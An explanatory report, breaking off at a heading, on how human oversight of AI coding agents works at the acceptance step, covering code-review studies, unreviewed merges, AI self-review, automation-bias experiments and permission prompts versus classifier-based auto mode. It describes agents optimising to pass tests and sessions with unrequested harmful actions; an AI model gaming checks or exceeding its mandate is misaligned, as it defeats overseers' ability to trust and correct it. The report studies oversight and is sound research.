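# What happens to oversight when AI takes over the acceptance step of work

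## What is the acceptance step, and what does it do?

The acceptance step is the decision that a piece of work is finished and may go into use. A teacher makes this decision when entering a grade, and a programmer makes it when merging a colleague's change into a shared program. Traditionally, a person made the decision after looking at the result. AI systems now make it too, sometimes about their own work or another AI's.

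Suppose a company wants to reward customers who pay for a year in advance, and a manager writes the request "take 10% off annual invoices". An AI agent, meaning a language model that can use tools such as a file editor and a command line, changes the calculation in the billing program, writes tests, runs them and reports "done". The tests pass. But the manager forgot to mention that the sales team's contracts give the discount only on the subscription, not on the installation fee that appears on the same invoice. If a colleague who knows the contracts decides whether the change goes live, they may notice the mistake within a minute. A machine that decides by comparing the code with the request will approve the change, because the code does what the manager asked for.

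### Producing, verifying, validating and accepting

*Work Agents* (2026) divides delegated work into three events: a requester states the task, an agent acts, and a check compares the result with the request. The billing change gets through all three. Splitting the check into two parts helps explain what went wrong.

Verification means checking that work meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that it is what people really wanted, including whether the requirements were right. NASA's systems engineering handbook says verification shows that "the product was done right" and validation shows that "the right product was done". Under the handbook, verification requires objective evidence for every "shall" statement in the specification. For validation, engineers put the product in its intended setting, with its future users where possible, and compare it with what those people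 expected. To avoid building systems that complete verification and then fail validation, the handbook advises engineers to describe early on how people will operate the system, and to keep talking to those people.

Definitions of validation vary. Course slides from UC Irvine quote a 1984 definition by the software engineer Barry Boehm in which validation also compares software with its requirements, though the slides then summarize it as "Am I building the right product?" The billing change would pass validation as well under the 1984 definition, so NASA's wider sense is the useful one here.

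Accepting a change is a separate act from checking it, because evidence is not permission. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes a control scheme in which each source of evidence may support only certain claims. A unit test, which runs a small piece of code and compares the result with an expected one, cannot establish that a person with authority approved the change. A static analyser, which inspects code without running it, cannot establish that anybody validated the intended use. Koch also points out that a correct test may belong to the wrong version of the code, and that a signed approval may cover an earlier version. The scheme is a design without production results, but the distinction between evidence and permission doesn't depend on it, since people can accept changes they haven't read or closely study changes they have no power to accept.

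When a product is built in several copies, NASA's handbook reserves full validation for the first one delivered, with acceptance testing preferred for the rest. Software changes can't be handled this way, because each one is a new design and has to be checked to see whether it is the right change.

### The acceptance step in software

Much of the evidence on acceptance comes from software, where the tools record who approved what. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge a set of changes, which collaborators can review and discuss first. Merging adds the changes to the shared code. (Meta calls the proposal a diff and says "land" for merge.) If a change turns out badly, a developer can revert it, which GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* describes as creating a new pull request that undoes the old one. Researchers often count reverts as a sign of bad acceptance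 decisions, but the measure is rough because it misses faults that haven't been noticed. The billing mistake, for example, might run for months before anyone noticed it.

*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how the step worked at Google. A programmer looks over their change and the results of automatic checks, then sends the change to a reviewer. The reviewer comments on particular lines, the programmer changes the code or replies, and the reviewer finally marks the change "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). Across about 9 million changes from 2014 to 2016, the median change modified 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median time for the whole process was under four hours.

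Even this light process involves several decisions. Google's published review rules require approval of three aspects of a change. For one of them, another engineer must check that the code is appropriate and does what its author claims. Sadowski and colleagues also describe requirements for ownership (someone responsible for that part of the code agrees) and readability (the code follows the house conventions). One reviewer can usually cover both.

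Teams can automate the final step of acceptance. GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request* explains auto-merge, a setting that merges a change as soon as it meets every requirement. The team decides whether those requirements include human approval.

### The jobs that human acceptance does

Sources differ on how many purposes review serves. The team behind Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code names two, the hosting company Vercel separates alignment from verification, and *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) collects ten benefits from earlier research. Most of these purposes fall under five jobs.

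People most often name catching errors as the reason for review. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and testers and 165 managers at Microsoft, and 44% of each group gave finding defects as their top reason for reviewing code. They then sorted 570 review comments by content. Only 78 (14%) concerned a defect, and most of those were small logic errors. At Google, Sadowski and colleagues asked 44 engineers about a change they had recently sent out for review, and two said the comments had found a bug.

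These counts don't show how good reviewers are at finding bugs, because neither study knew how many bugs the changes contained. A low count could mean that reviewers miss bugs or that there were few to find. Bacchelli and Bird lean towards the first explanation. Their interviewees complained of colleagues who comment on formatting because it is easy, and the programmers they surveyed rated finding defects as the task that requires the deepest understanding of a change.

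Judging whether a change is fit for purpose takes knowledge that the change doesn't contain. Greiler, in *From Peer Review to Self-Review*, describes the billing problem in general form: a developer misunderstands a requirement and passes it to an agent, and the resulting code, tests, explanation and AI review are consistent but rest on the same false premise. The developer has plenty of context but is poorly placed to see the mistake, having framed the task. A colleague may know about a constraint that nobody wrote down.

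Acceptance also authorises use. *A-SAW* (2026) describes a workflow in which an AI drafts software architecture documents. Each document names the agent until a human expert has reviewed it. In production, the practitioner's name replaces the agent's, and "signing is what transfers responsibility". In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of how AI has changed developers' work, one developer calls themselves a "gatekeeper" and takes responsibility for AI-generated work before it merges. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, cites earlier research in which developers explicitly said they don't want AI to merge changes by itself or take final accountability. A person can do this job well without finding any faults, as long as they had the power to refuse.

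A fourth job is spreading understanding. One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand, and that review also ensured more than one person knew each part. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) attributes much of this to senior engineers being able to read code faster than juniors could write it. Review therefore kept pace, and teams learned how their systems fitted together as a side effect.

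Finally, reviewers send corrections back to the producer. The largest group of comments in the Microsoft sample, 29%, proposed improvements unrelated to correctness, such as clearer code or the removal of unused parts. Google developers in their first year typically receive more than twice as many comments per change as colleagues who have been there longer. The purpose of review also depends on the relationship between reviewer and author. *Modern code review*, Reid's notes on the Google study, lists education and maintaining norms for new team members, and gatekeeping for other teams.

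Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents can now serve every stated goal of review at lower cost. An agent can consider the whole test suite and the history of each function, while a person reads only the changed lines, and it can write an explanation for anyone who wants one. Monperrus adds that people tend to approve AI-written code without real scrutiny, because the code looks right, the tests pass and scrutiny costs too much. The paper relies on existing evidence about capability and includes no new experiments.

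The paper lists four goals: finding defects, enforcing style, transferring knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. The list omits fitness for purpose and authorisation, but both reappear in the exceptions. Monperrus keeps human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable, and expects developers to spend more time specifying what they want. He also concedes that teams may lose the informal conversations that pass on unwritten knowledge. The remaining disagreement is narrower than the title suggests and is mostly about how many changes should count as exceptions.

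### Five arrangements

Teams can divide the acceptance step between people and machines in five main ways, listed here from the most human inspection to the least.

1. A person inspects the work. The reviewer opens the billing change, reads the calculation and decides. Google's process was of this kind, with automatic checks as an aid.
2. A person approves on the strength of an AI's report. The reviewer sees a summary and test results, and may never open the code. Osmani, in *Own the Outer Loop*, describes agents that investigate, implement and verify, after which the human owner of the system looks at their evidence and decides whether to proceed.
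3. AI accepts low-risk work and people take the rest. Software sorts each change into a risk tier, a class that decides how much human review it needs. Houck gives the example of RADAR at Meta, which automates review for selected changes of low to medium risk and routes riskier ones to people.
4. A separate AI accepts. One agent writes the change and another decides on it, as Monperrus recommends for most routine work.
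5. The producing AI accepts its own work. In the model that *Agentic Software* (2026) sets out, the agent plans, executes, validates and delivers, and a human audits the outcome afterwards.

The boundaries between the five arrangements are less clear in practice. A merge record can look identical whether the reviewer read the code or only the AI's summary of it, so logs of human approvals are weak evidence of how much inspection took place. Some self-review also happens in all five arrangements. Monperrus describes a coding agent as a model in a loop that calls tools and repeats until it reaches a goal or meets a stopping condition, so something in the loop has to decide when to stop. "Right now AI sort of just stops," one developer complains in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*. Participants in that study responded by building checks that compare the output with a written description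 of the finished result. Such checks carry their own risk. According to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), agents that build and test software in this way work towards passing the tests, which is not the same as serving the user.

These arrangements are different from levels of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The scale measures how involved the user is while the agent works. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomy by authority over four things: executing tasks, breaking them down, starting them and reorganising the collaboration. Accepting the result is not one of the four, though the model lets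 a team add human approval as a constraint. An agent could work unsupervised all night and still have a person review every line before accepting it, while someone who directs an agent step by step could merge the result unread.

### AI judges and their scores

An AI judge is a language model that decides whether work is correct or complete. Developers give it the request, the change and perhaps the test results, and it returns a verdict or a score, such as 0.9 for a change that is probably correct.

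Researchers often rate such judges by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen good change higher than a randomly chosen bad one. A judge that guesses gets 0.5, one that ranks four out of five such pairs correctly gets 0.8, and a perfect judge gets 1.

AUROC measures only how well a judge ranks changes. Before the judge can accept anything, somebody has to choose the score at which a change passes. A lower threshold produces more false acceptances (decisions to accept defective work), while a higher one rejects more good work. Two teams could use the same judge, with the same AUROC, and accept quite different numbers of defective changes because they chose different thresholds.

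### Counting the defects that escape

The number of defective items that get past the acceptance step depends on how much work arrives as well as on how good the checker is:

escaped defects = N × d × (1 − c × r)

Here N is the number of items, d the share that is defective, c the share that someone or something examines, and r the chance that an examination catches a defect. Of the N × d defective items, the checker examines a fraction c and catches a fraction r of those, and the rest escape. The formula assumes that the checker picks items without regard to their quality and that every defect it catches is properly repaired.

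Two cases with invented numbers:

| | Slower production, weaker checker | Faster production, better checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items (N) | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Defective share (d) | 5% | 5% |
| Defective items | 50 | 150 |
| Share examined (c) | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of a catch (r) | 60% | 80% |
| Caught | 30 | 120 |
| Escaped | 20 | 30 |

The better checker lets more defects through in total, 30 instead of 20, even though the escape rate falls from 2% to 1%. A customer support desk has to deal with the total. To hold escapes at 20 with 3,000 items, the checker would have to catch about 87% of defects. Rising volume is a realistic assumption, since Houck reports that changes per developer per month at Meta rose 51% over a year. As for the 60% in the table, *Attitudes, Beliefs, and Development Data Concerning Agile Software Development Practices* (2019) repeats an old rule of thumb that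 peer review catches around 60% of defects. That figure probably shouldn't be taken as a measurement of modern review, given how few review comments at Microsoft concerned defects.

The formula also shows why a team might sort work by risk. Suppose people can examine only 1,000 of the 3,000 items and still catch 80% of the defects in the items they examine. If they choose items at random, 110 defective items escape. Now suppose that 110 of the 150 defective items are in a high-risk group of 1,000, and people examine that group. They catch 88 and miss 22. The other 40 are among the 2,000 items nobody examined, so 62 escape in total. This gain comes entirely from the sorting, so it disappears if the risk tiers are wrong.

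The chance of catching a defect depends on the kind of defect, which a single value of r doesn't show. An AI judge might catch nearly every arithmetic error in the billing program. But if it has only the manager's request to check the program against, its chance of catching the installation-fee mistake is close to zero, whatever its AUROC on coding errors.

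## How much AI-made work is accepted without a person looking?

In mid-2025, more than half of the coding agents' pull requests that public software projects merged had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, close to the rate for requests written by people (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*). These figures are the most direct answer available because they cover only merged changes. Other counts differ widely, mostly because researchers chose different projects and counted different things as review.

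All of these counts concern programming. GitHub keeps a public record of who commented on a change and who merged it. A support chatbot's reply or an AI-drafted letter may go out without any such record, so these counts are a poor guide to how often people check AI's work in customer service or in offices.

### Requests with no recorded review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from users, which roughly measure popularity). About 61% of the requests had no recorded review, 23% had review comments only from AI agents, and 16% had at least one comment from a person.

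A comment from a person isn't always a review. Of the 11,118 human comments, 28% were instructions to an agent, for example to fix a failing check, and 7% were commands to other automated tools. Duma and colleagues counted the other 65% as human review, but that group includes "lgtm" and "thanks" as well as detailed criticism. They tried to separate the two kinds but gave up because the people labelling the comments often disagreed. Some of the 16% may therefore be changes that nobody evaluated.

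The 61% is uncertain in the other direction. GitHub lets a reviewer approve a change without writing anything, and Duma and colleagues counted these silent approvals as no review because they couldn't distinguish them from real neglect. A programmer might also read the code on their own computer or discuss it with a colleague, leaving no record on GitHub.

It's also unclear how many of the unreviewed requests were merged into the shared code, because Duma and colleagues don't report merges. The maintainers (the people who run a project) may have closed or ignored many of them. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about AI-written requests. Reviewers were more likely to postpone or reject a request if it lacked a clear explanation or evidence of testing, or if nobody seemed ready to take responsibility for the code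 after the merge. If a maintainer ignores a request for these reasons, it has no recorded review, but it hasn't been accepted.

The choice of projects matters even more. Duma and colleagues also compared agents' requests with people's requests in projects for which they had both:

| Who left review comments | Agent-written requests (9,616) | Human-written requests (5,574) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
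| Only AI agents | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI agents | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Only people | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In these projects, agents' requests were slightly less likely than people's to go without review. About the same share had any human comment, 30.1% of agents' requests and 30.8% of people's. But among reviewed requests, people were the only reviewers for 8.1% of agents' requests, compared with 25.2% of people's. Instructions to agents made up 26% of human comments on agents' requests and under 2% of those on people's requests.

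Subtracting these projects from the full sample leaves 23,980 agent requests, 74% of which had no recorded review. So the 61% figure comes largely from projects with no human comparison. These projects may review very little of anything. Duma and colleagues also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so even the comparison within the same projects can't isolate the effect of AI authorship.

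A reviewer who reads a change, finds a fault and tells an agent to fix it has done much the same review work as one who writes to a human colleague. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, who found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. That figure covers only changes that a person reviewed, so it doesn't rule out that many others got no human attention.

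### Changes that people merged without review

To study merging directly, Agarwal and colleagues sampled 3,000 public projects with at least ten stars, each of which had received pull requests from both agents and people between May and November 2025. They retrieved 2,860 of the projects, with over two and a half million pull requests, and followed them until February 2026.

The rate for agents' requests fell from over 50% to about 12%, while the rate for human-written requests stayed near 14%. Among projects that merged agents' requests, the share that merged every one of them without review also fell, from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. The median time to merge an agent's request rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours, while for people's requests it rose from about five hours to eight. Duma and colleagues' numbers may partly describe the early period when merging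 without review was common, because they come from AIDev, a dataset that Li and colleagues introduced in 2025.

Even in that period, the median project's rate of merging without review was close to zero in every month, for agents' requests as well as people's. The rate above 50% pools all requests, so a minority of projects that merged many unreviewed changes must have pushed it up.

A rising share of reviewed changes doesn't mean the reviews are good. Agarwal and colleagues contrast the rise they found with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more of the agents' code over time and commented on it less. Both findings can be true, because a project can review more of its changes while each reviewer looks less closely.

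Projects that skipped some reviews did so more often for some kinds of agents' changes than for others. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without human review, 41% of refactorings (changes that reorganise code without altering what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rate ranged only from 8% for new features to 14% for changes to the system that automatically builds and tests the code. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects were sorting agents' changes by perceived risk.

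That policy is sensible if the perceptions are right, but they may be wrong about tests. A faulty test can let faulty code through, even though it looks harmless because it can't break the product by itself. In the billing example, an agent might write a test that expects the discount to apply to the installation fee. Once a team merges it, the test will pass the faulty calculation and fail a correct one.

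### Whether the agent's operator counts as a reviewer

Somebody usually starts a coding agent, and that person may be the only one who looks at the result. Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged requests by which people took part in the review, then averaged the shares across projects:

| People who took part | Agent-written requests | Human-written requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
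| Only the author, or the agent's operator | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The 34.5% in the first row is much higher than the 12% for February 2026. It weights small and large projects equally and covers the whole period, including the early months.

In the table, independent review is either much rarer or more common for AI-made work than for human work, depending on who counts as the author. If the agent is a tool and its operator is the author, somebody other than the author took part in reviewing about 25% of agents' requests, compared with 48% of people's requests. If the agent is the author and the operator is an independent reviewer, the figure for agents' requests rises to about 66%. Agarwal and colleagues regard both readings as defensible and don't choose between them.

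Whether to treat the operator as the author probably depends on the kind of mistake. An operator who didn't write the code sees it fairly fresh and can spot an arithmetic error. But if the request itself was wrong, as in the billing example, the operator who wrote it is unlikely to notice. It therefore makes sense to treat the operator as the author when judging fitness for purpose, and by that measure the human check on agents' work is considerably weaker.

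### AI reviews of AI-written requests

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, counted pull requests that AI systems both wrote and reviewed. They searched public GitHub records from January 2024 to April 2026 for signatures that AI products leave, such as a standard line naming Claude as co-author or an account that only the vendor controls. They found 2,830,284 pull requests written by AI agents, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one identifiable AI review.

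In 208,145 of those requests, or 84%, the same product wrote and reviewed the change. A different product reviewed 45,269 requests, and 4,773 had both kinds of review. Between the first and third quarters of 2025, requests with a same-product review rose from 40 to 57,080, and requests with a review from another product rose from 57 to 25,492.

Whether another company's AI reviews the work depends heavily on which agent wrote it. Among requests reviewed by AI, GitHub's Copilot reviewed 96% of its own, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed 54% of its own. Other products did almost all the AI reviewing of requests from Claude Code and Cursor. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb note that same-product review may be part of an integrated workflow. If so, many teams may have it by default, without having decided that an agent should check its own work.

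The 84% only loosely indicates how much self-review takes place, because one product can run several language models and two products can run the same one.

The 8.8% is also a low estimate. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb discarded 38% of the candidate requests because they lacked a strong enough signature, and they could miss an AI review that left no signature. Duma and colleagues found AI comments on about 35% of agents' requests in their sample of more popular projects. Both figures measure how often AI reviewed requests, not how often it accepted them. An AI review is usually a set of comments, and a person may still read them and decide whether to merge. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb didn't collect human reviews, so their data can't show how often an AI was the only reviewer.

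The median wait for the first AI review was 4.7 minutes when the product that made the change also reviewed it and 1.2 minutes when another product did, counting only cases with usable timestamps. A person who opens the request an hour later will often find an AI review already there.

### Reports from inside companies

Most commercial code is private, so the evidence about companies comes mainly from surveys and official statements. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026, in VentureBeat) reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

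In one survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. This doesn't mean that AI accepts 47% of the code. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so evidently many organisations do both.

Manual review doesn't always give the reviewer a full understanding of the change. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Most (58%) said they grasp the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. In addition, 74% said a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This filters out false alarms but can't catch defects the tool missed.

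CodeRabbit, the sponsor, sells AI review and benefits from the finding that human reviewers are overloaded, so the 45% figure for respondents who named review capacity as their biggest bottleneck deserves some caution. The 82% figure is less convenient for CodeRabbit and perhaps more believable for that reason, although people may overstate how diligently their teams review. Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track the defects that reach production, so few could check either answer against results.

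Other surveys give different numbers because their questions differ. A separate report from LeadDev found that 57% of organisations require manual human review of all AI-generated code. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 *State of Code* report, and 48% said they always verify AI-generated code before committing it. Committing saves a change to the project's history, normally before a colleague reviews it, so code that a developer commits without checking might still be reviewed later.

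Few open-source projects have formal rules on AI use. Rahman and colleagues cite a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories they examined. About 87 of those policies (74%) require human involvement. The other projects may well expect a person to look at AI-made work, but they haven't written that into an AI policy.

Large AI developers also report that people remain involved. The Decoder's article *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* quotes the company as saying human developers review that code. The share was 25% in October 2024, so Google's engineers have far more AI-written code to review than they did then. In the statement, Google doesn't say how closely they read it.

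Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly finds that some components of AI research and development are becoming automated "but humans remain involved". However, a person can be involved by setting an agent's task and correcting its course without inspecting the finished change before it is accepted.

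## Which checks do people perform when they are asked to approve?

People approving the output of a mostly reliable machine tend to check little of it, especially when they have other work at the same time. Psychologists showed this in flight simulators decades before coding agents existed, and the first measurements with agents look similar. An AI judge would replace these people, so it should be compared with their actual detection rates.

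### Watching a machine that usually works

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job makes the rest harder. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers couldn't automate, and has to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Watching is exhausting, and because the machine does the everyday work, the operator doesn't practice the skills needed when it fails. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training than they did before automation.

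Anyone who approves an AI's work may fail to check it, or may check it but no longer know enough to judge it. People lose skill over months or years, so short experiments on monitoring mostly concern the failure to check.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to notice. The share it caught was constant for some participants, either low or high, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at detecting its failures, which the researchers took as evidence of automation complacency.

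Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so predictability, as well as a good record, seems to put people at ease.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and changes in the routine's reliability made no difference. Evidently people can watch a display for half an hour if nothing else needs their attention. A programmer who reviews one agent's changes while directing three others is more like the participants who also had to steer.

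### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid gave no warning. In an error of commission, the person follows the aid's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment on both with 80 students, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Each student kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Across eight flights of about eight minutes each, 100 events needed a response.

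Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told them the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always accurate. The aid displayed nothing for six events, and for six others it recommended something that the instruments contradicted.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
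| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" follows from the other figures by subtraction.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong recommendations. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) gives the same percentages from the published paper. The 65% is a share of the wrong recommendations, not of the students. Only one student resisted all six wrong recommendations, and 23% followed every one.

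The aid still improved the total score. Students gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each failure does, and the experiment counted them all equally.

The students relied on the aid even though they thought it was less reliable than it was. On average they believed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. How much people say they trust AI in surveys may therefore be a poor guide to how much they check.

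Pilots behaved similarly in simulated flights described by Aviation Today. Before the flights, researchers reminded them of five signs of an engine fire besides the warning system. When the system then signaled a fire that didn't exist, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

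Both errors have equivalents in code review. If an AI reviewer leaves no comment on a faulty line, a person may miss it too. If an agent reports that a change is complete and tested, a person may approve it even though the code on the screen contradicts the report.

### Attention, expertise and training

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects in which attention plays a central part. A person with several tasks gives their limited attention to the ones that won't get done otherwise. The automated task seems to be getting done, so it gets less attention.

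Skitka separates two explanations of commission errors, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence. People may act before they look for that evidence, or they may see it and give it less weight than the advice. Placing test results next to the approve button should therefore help people who wouldn't have looked for them, but it won't do much for people who discount them.

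Expertise offers limited protection against complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey report that both experts and novices become complacent, and conclude that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong recommendations from a computer aid made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the least experienced were the most likely to follow the wrong advice.

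Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which may be slightly too strong. In a study of two-person crews and people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following a wrong instruction) but not errors of omission (missing a problem the automation didn't flag). A plausible reason is that a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to suspect, while a missing alert doesn't. For AI review, this suggests that a warning such as "check the agent's claims" will help reviewers catch false claims more than omissions.

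The crews were as likely as the people working alone to make both kinds of error. Requiring two people to approve each change may therefore add less protection than it seems to if both rely on the same AI report.

### When it is sensible to check less

Some of this neglect may be reasonable. Checking takes time, and somebody who checked an excellent system as often as a poor one would waste a good deal of it. Let t be the cost of a check and L the loss if a defect escapes. As before, d is the chance that an item is defective and r the chance that a check catches the defect. A check is worth making when

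d × r × L > t

Suppose that checking a change takes two minutes and catches 80% of defects, and that a missed defect takes three hours to repair. Checking saves time only if more than about 1.4% of changes are defective, so a programmer who approves changes without checking them is using their time well if 1% are defective. But if a missed defect takes 100 hours to repair, perhaps because the company has to correct a year of invoices, checking saves time if more than one change in 2,400 is defective.

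A missed failure is weak evidence of complacency, because even a person who looks as often as they should will miss some failures that happen between looks. To identify complacency, researchers have to work out how often a person should look, given the failure rate and the stakes, and then measure how often they do, for example by tracking their eyes or logging which readings they open. Someone who looks less often than they should is complacent, whether or not they miss a failure.

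The detection rates in the older experiments don't fully meet this standard. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's participants had to take their eyes off the steering to monitor the routine, so some of their neglect could have been sensible. That argument is weaker for the students who followed wrong recommendations. Based on the figures in the table, the aid would have stopped being useful only if it had failed on about a fifth of events, assuming the students behaved the same way throughout. That is a good reason to have the aid, but hardly a reason to follow it when it contradicted a gauge on the same screen that they knew was accurate.

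### Permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or modified a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts, and over time many stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the acceptance rate at 97%.

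People who read every command carefully might still approve 97% of them, because most are probably harmless. To test whether people read carefully, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

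Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. If both had guarded the same sessions, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. This suggests that people can't be relied on to catch what the AI misses.

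The test is limited evidence because Anthropic used the result to justify making auto mode the default, and because the testers worked in an artificial environment where a deleted file would not have mattered to them. Developers may be more careful with their own projects, but the testers knew they were being evaluated, which also normally makes people more careful.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Low stakes can't easily explain the drop, because the stakes were the same at the start. Part of it may be because people who approve quickly see more prompts, and so make up more of the later group. It may also be rational to expect another harmless prompt after fifty harmless ones, though reading one line takes only seconds.

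Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Another model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the comparison provides no evidence that manual approval worked better in practice than in the experiment.

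### From approving each step to stepping in

Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and most of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode with no permission prompts. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that people hadn't switched off.

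Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how habits change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users who had completed about ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from when it starts until it stops.)

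Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action in advance and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% doesn't establish that experienced users notice more problems. Users who have switched off the approval prompts can no longer object by refusing one, so they have to interrupt instead.

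Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the user stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

Bainbridge worried about relying on people to step in when needed. This works if the user is watching, but the main attraction of an agent that runs for an hour is that its user can do something else meanwhile, and competing work made people poor monitors in the simulator. Some evidence from Anthropic's own staff points the other way. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they may have intervened less because they had less to correct.

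### Approving an action is different from accepting a result

A permission prompt appears before the agent acts. The user decides whether the agent may delete a folder or send data to a server, and if the action is irreversible, this is the only useful time to object. The acceptance step comes afterwards, when the reviewer can see the whole result and decide whether it is right.

Either decision can go well while the other goes badly. In the billing example, the agent might ask permission to open a file, edit it and run the tests. These actions are all safe, and a careful user would allow them, but the discount on the installation fee would still be wrong. An agent could also produce a correct billing program after copying customer records to a public website.

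The prompt figures can't be used to estimate how many defective changes reviewers accept. Developers face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, each about a single command, whereas pull requests arrive less often and each contains a finished piece of work. The effect of repetition probably applies to both.

### What reviewers of code look at

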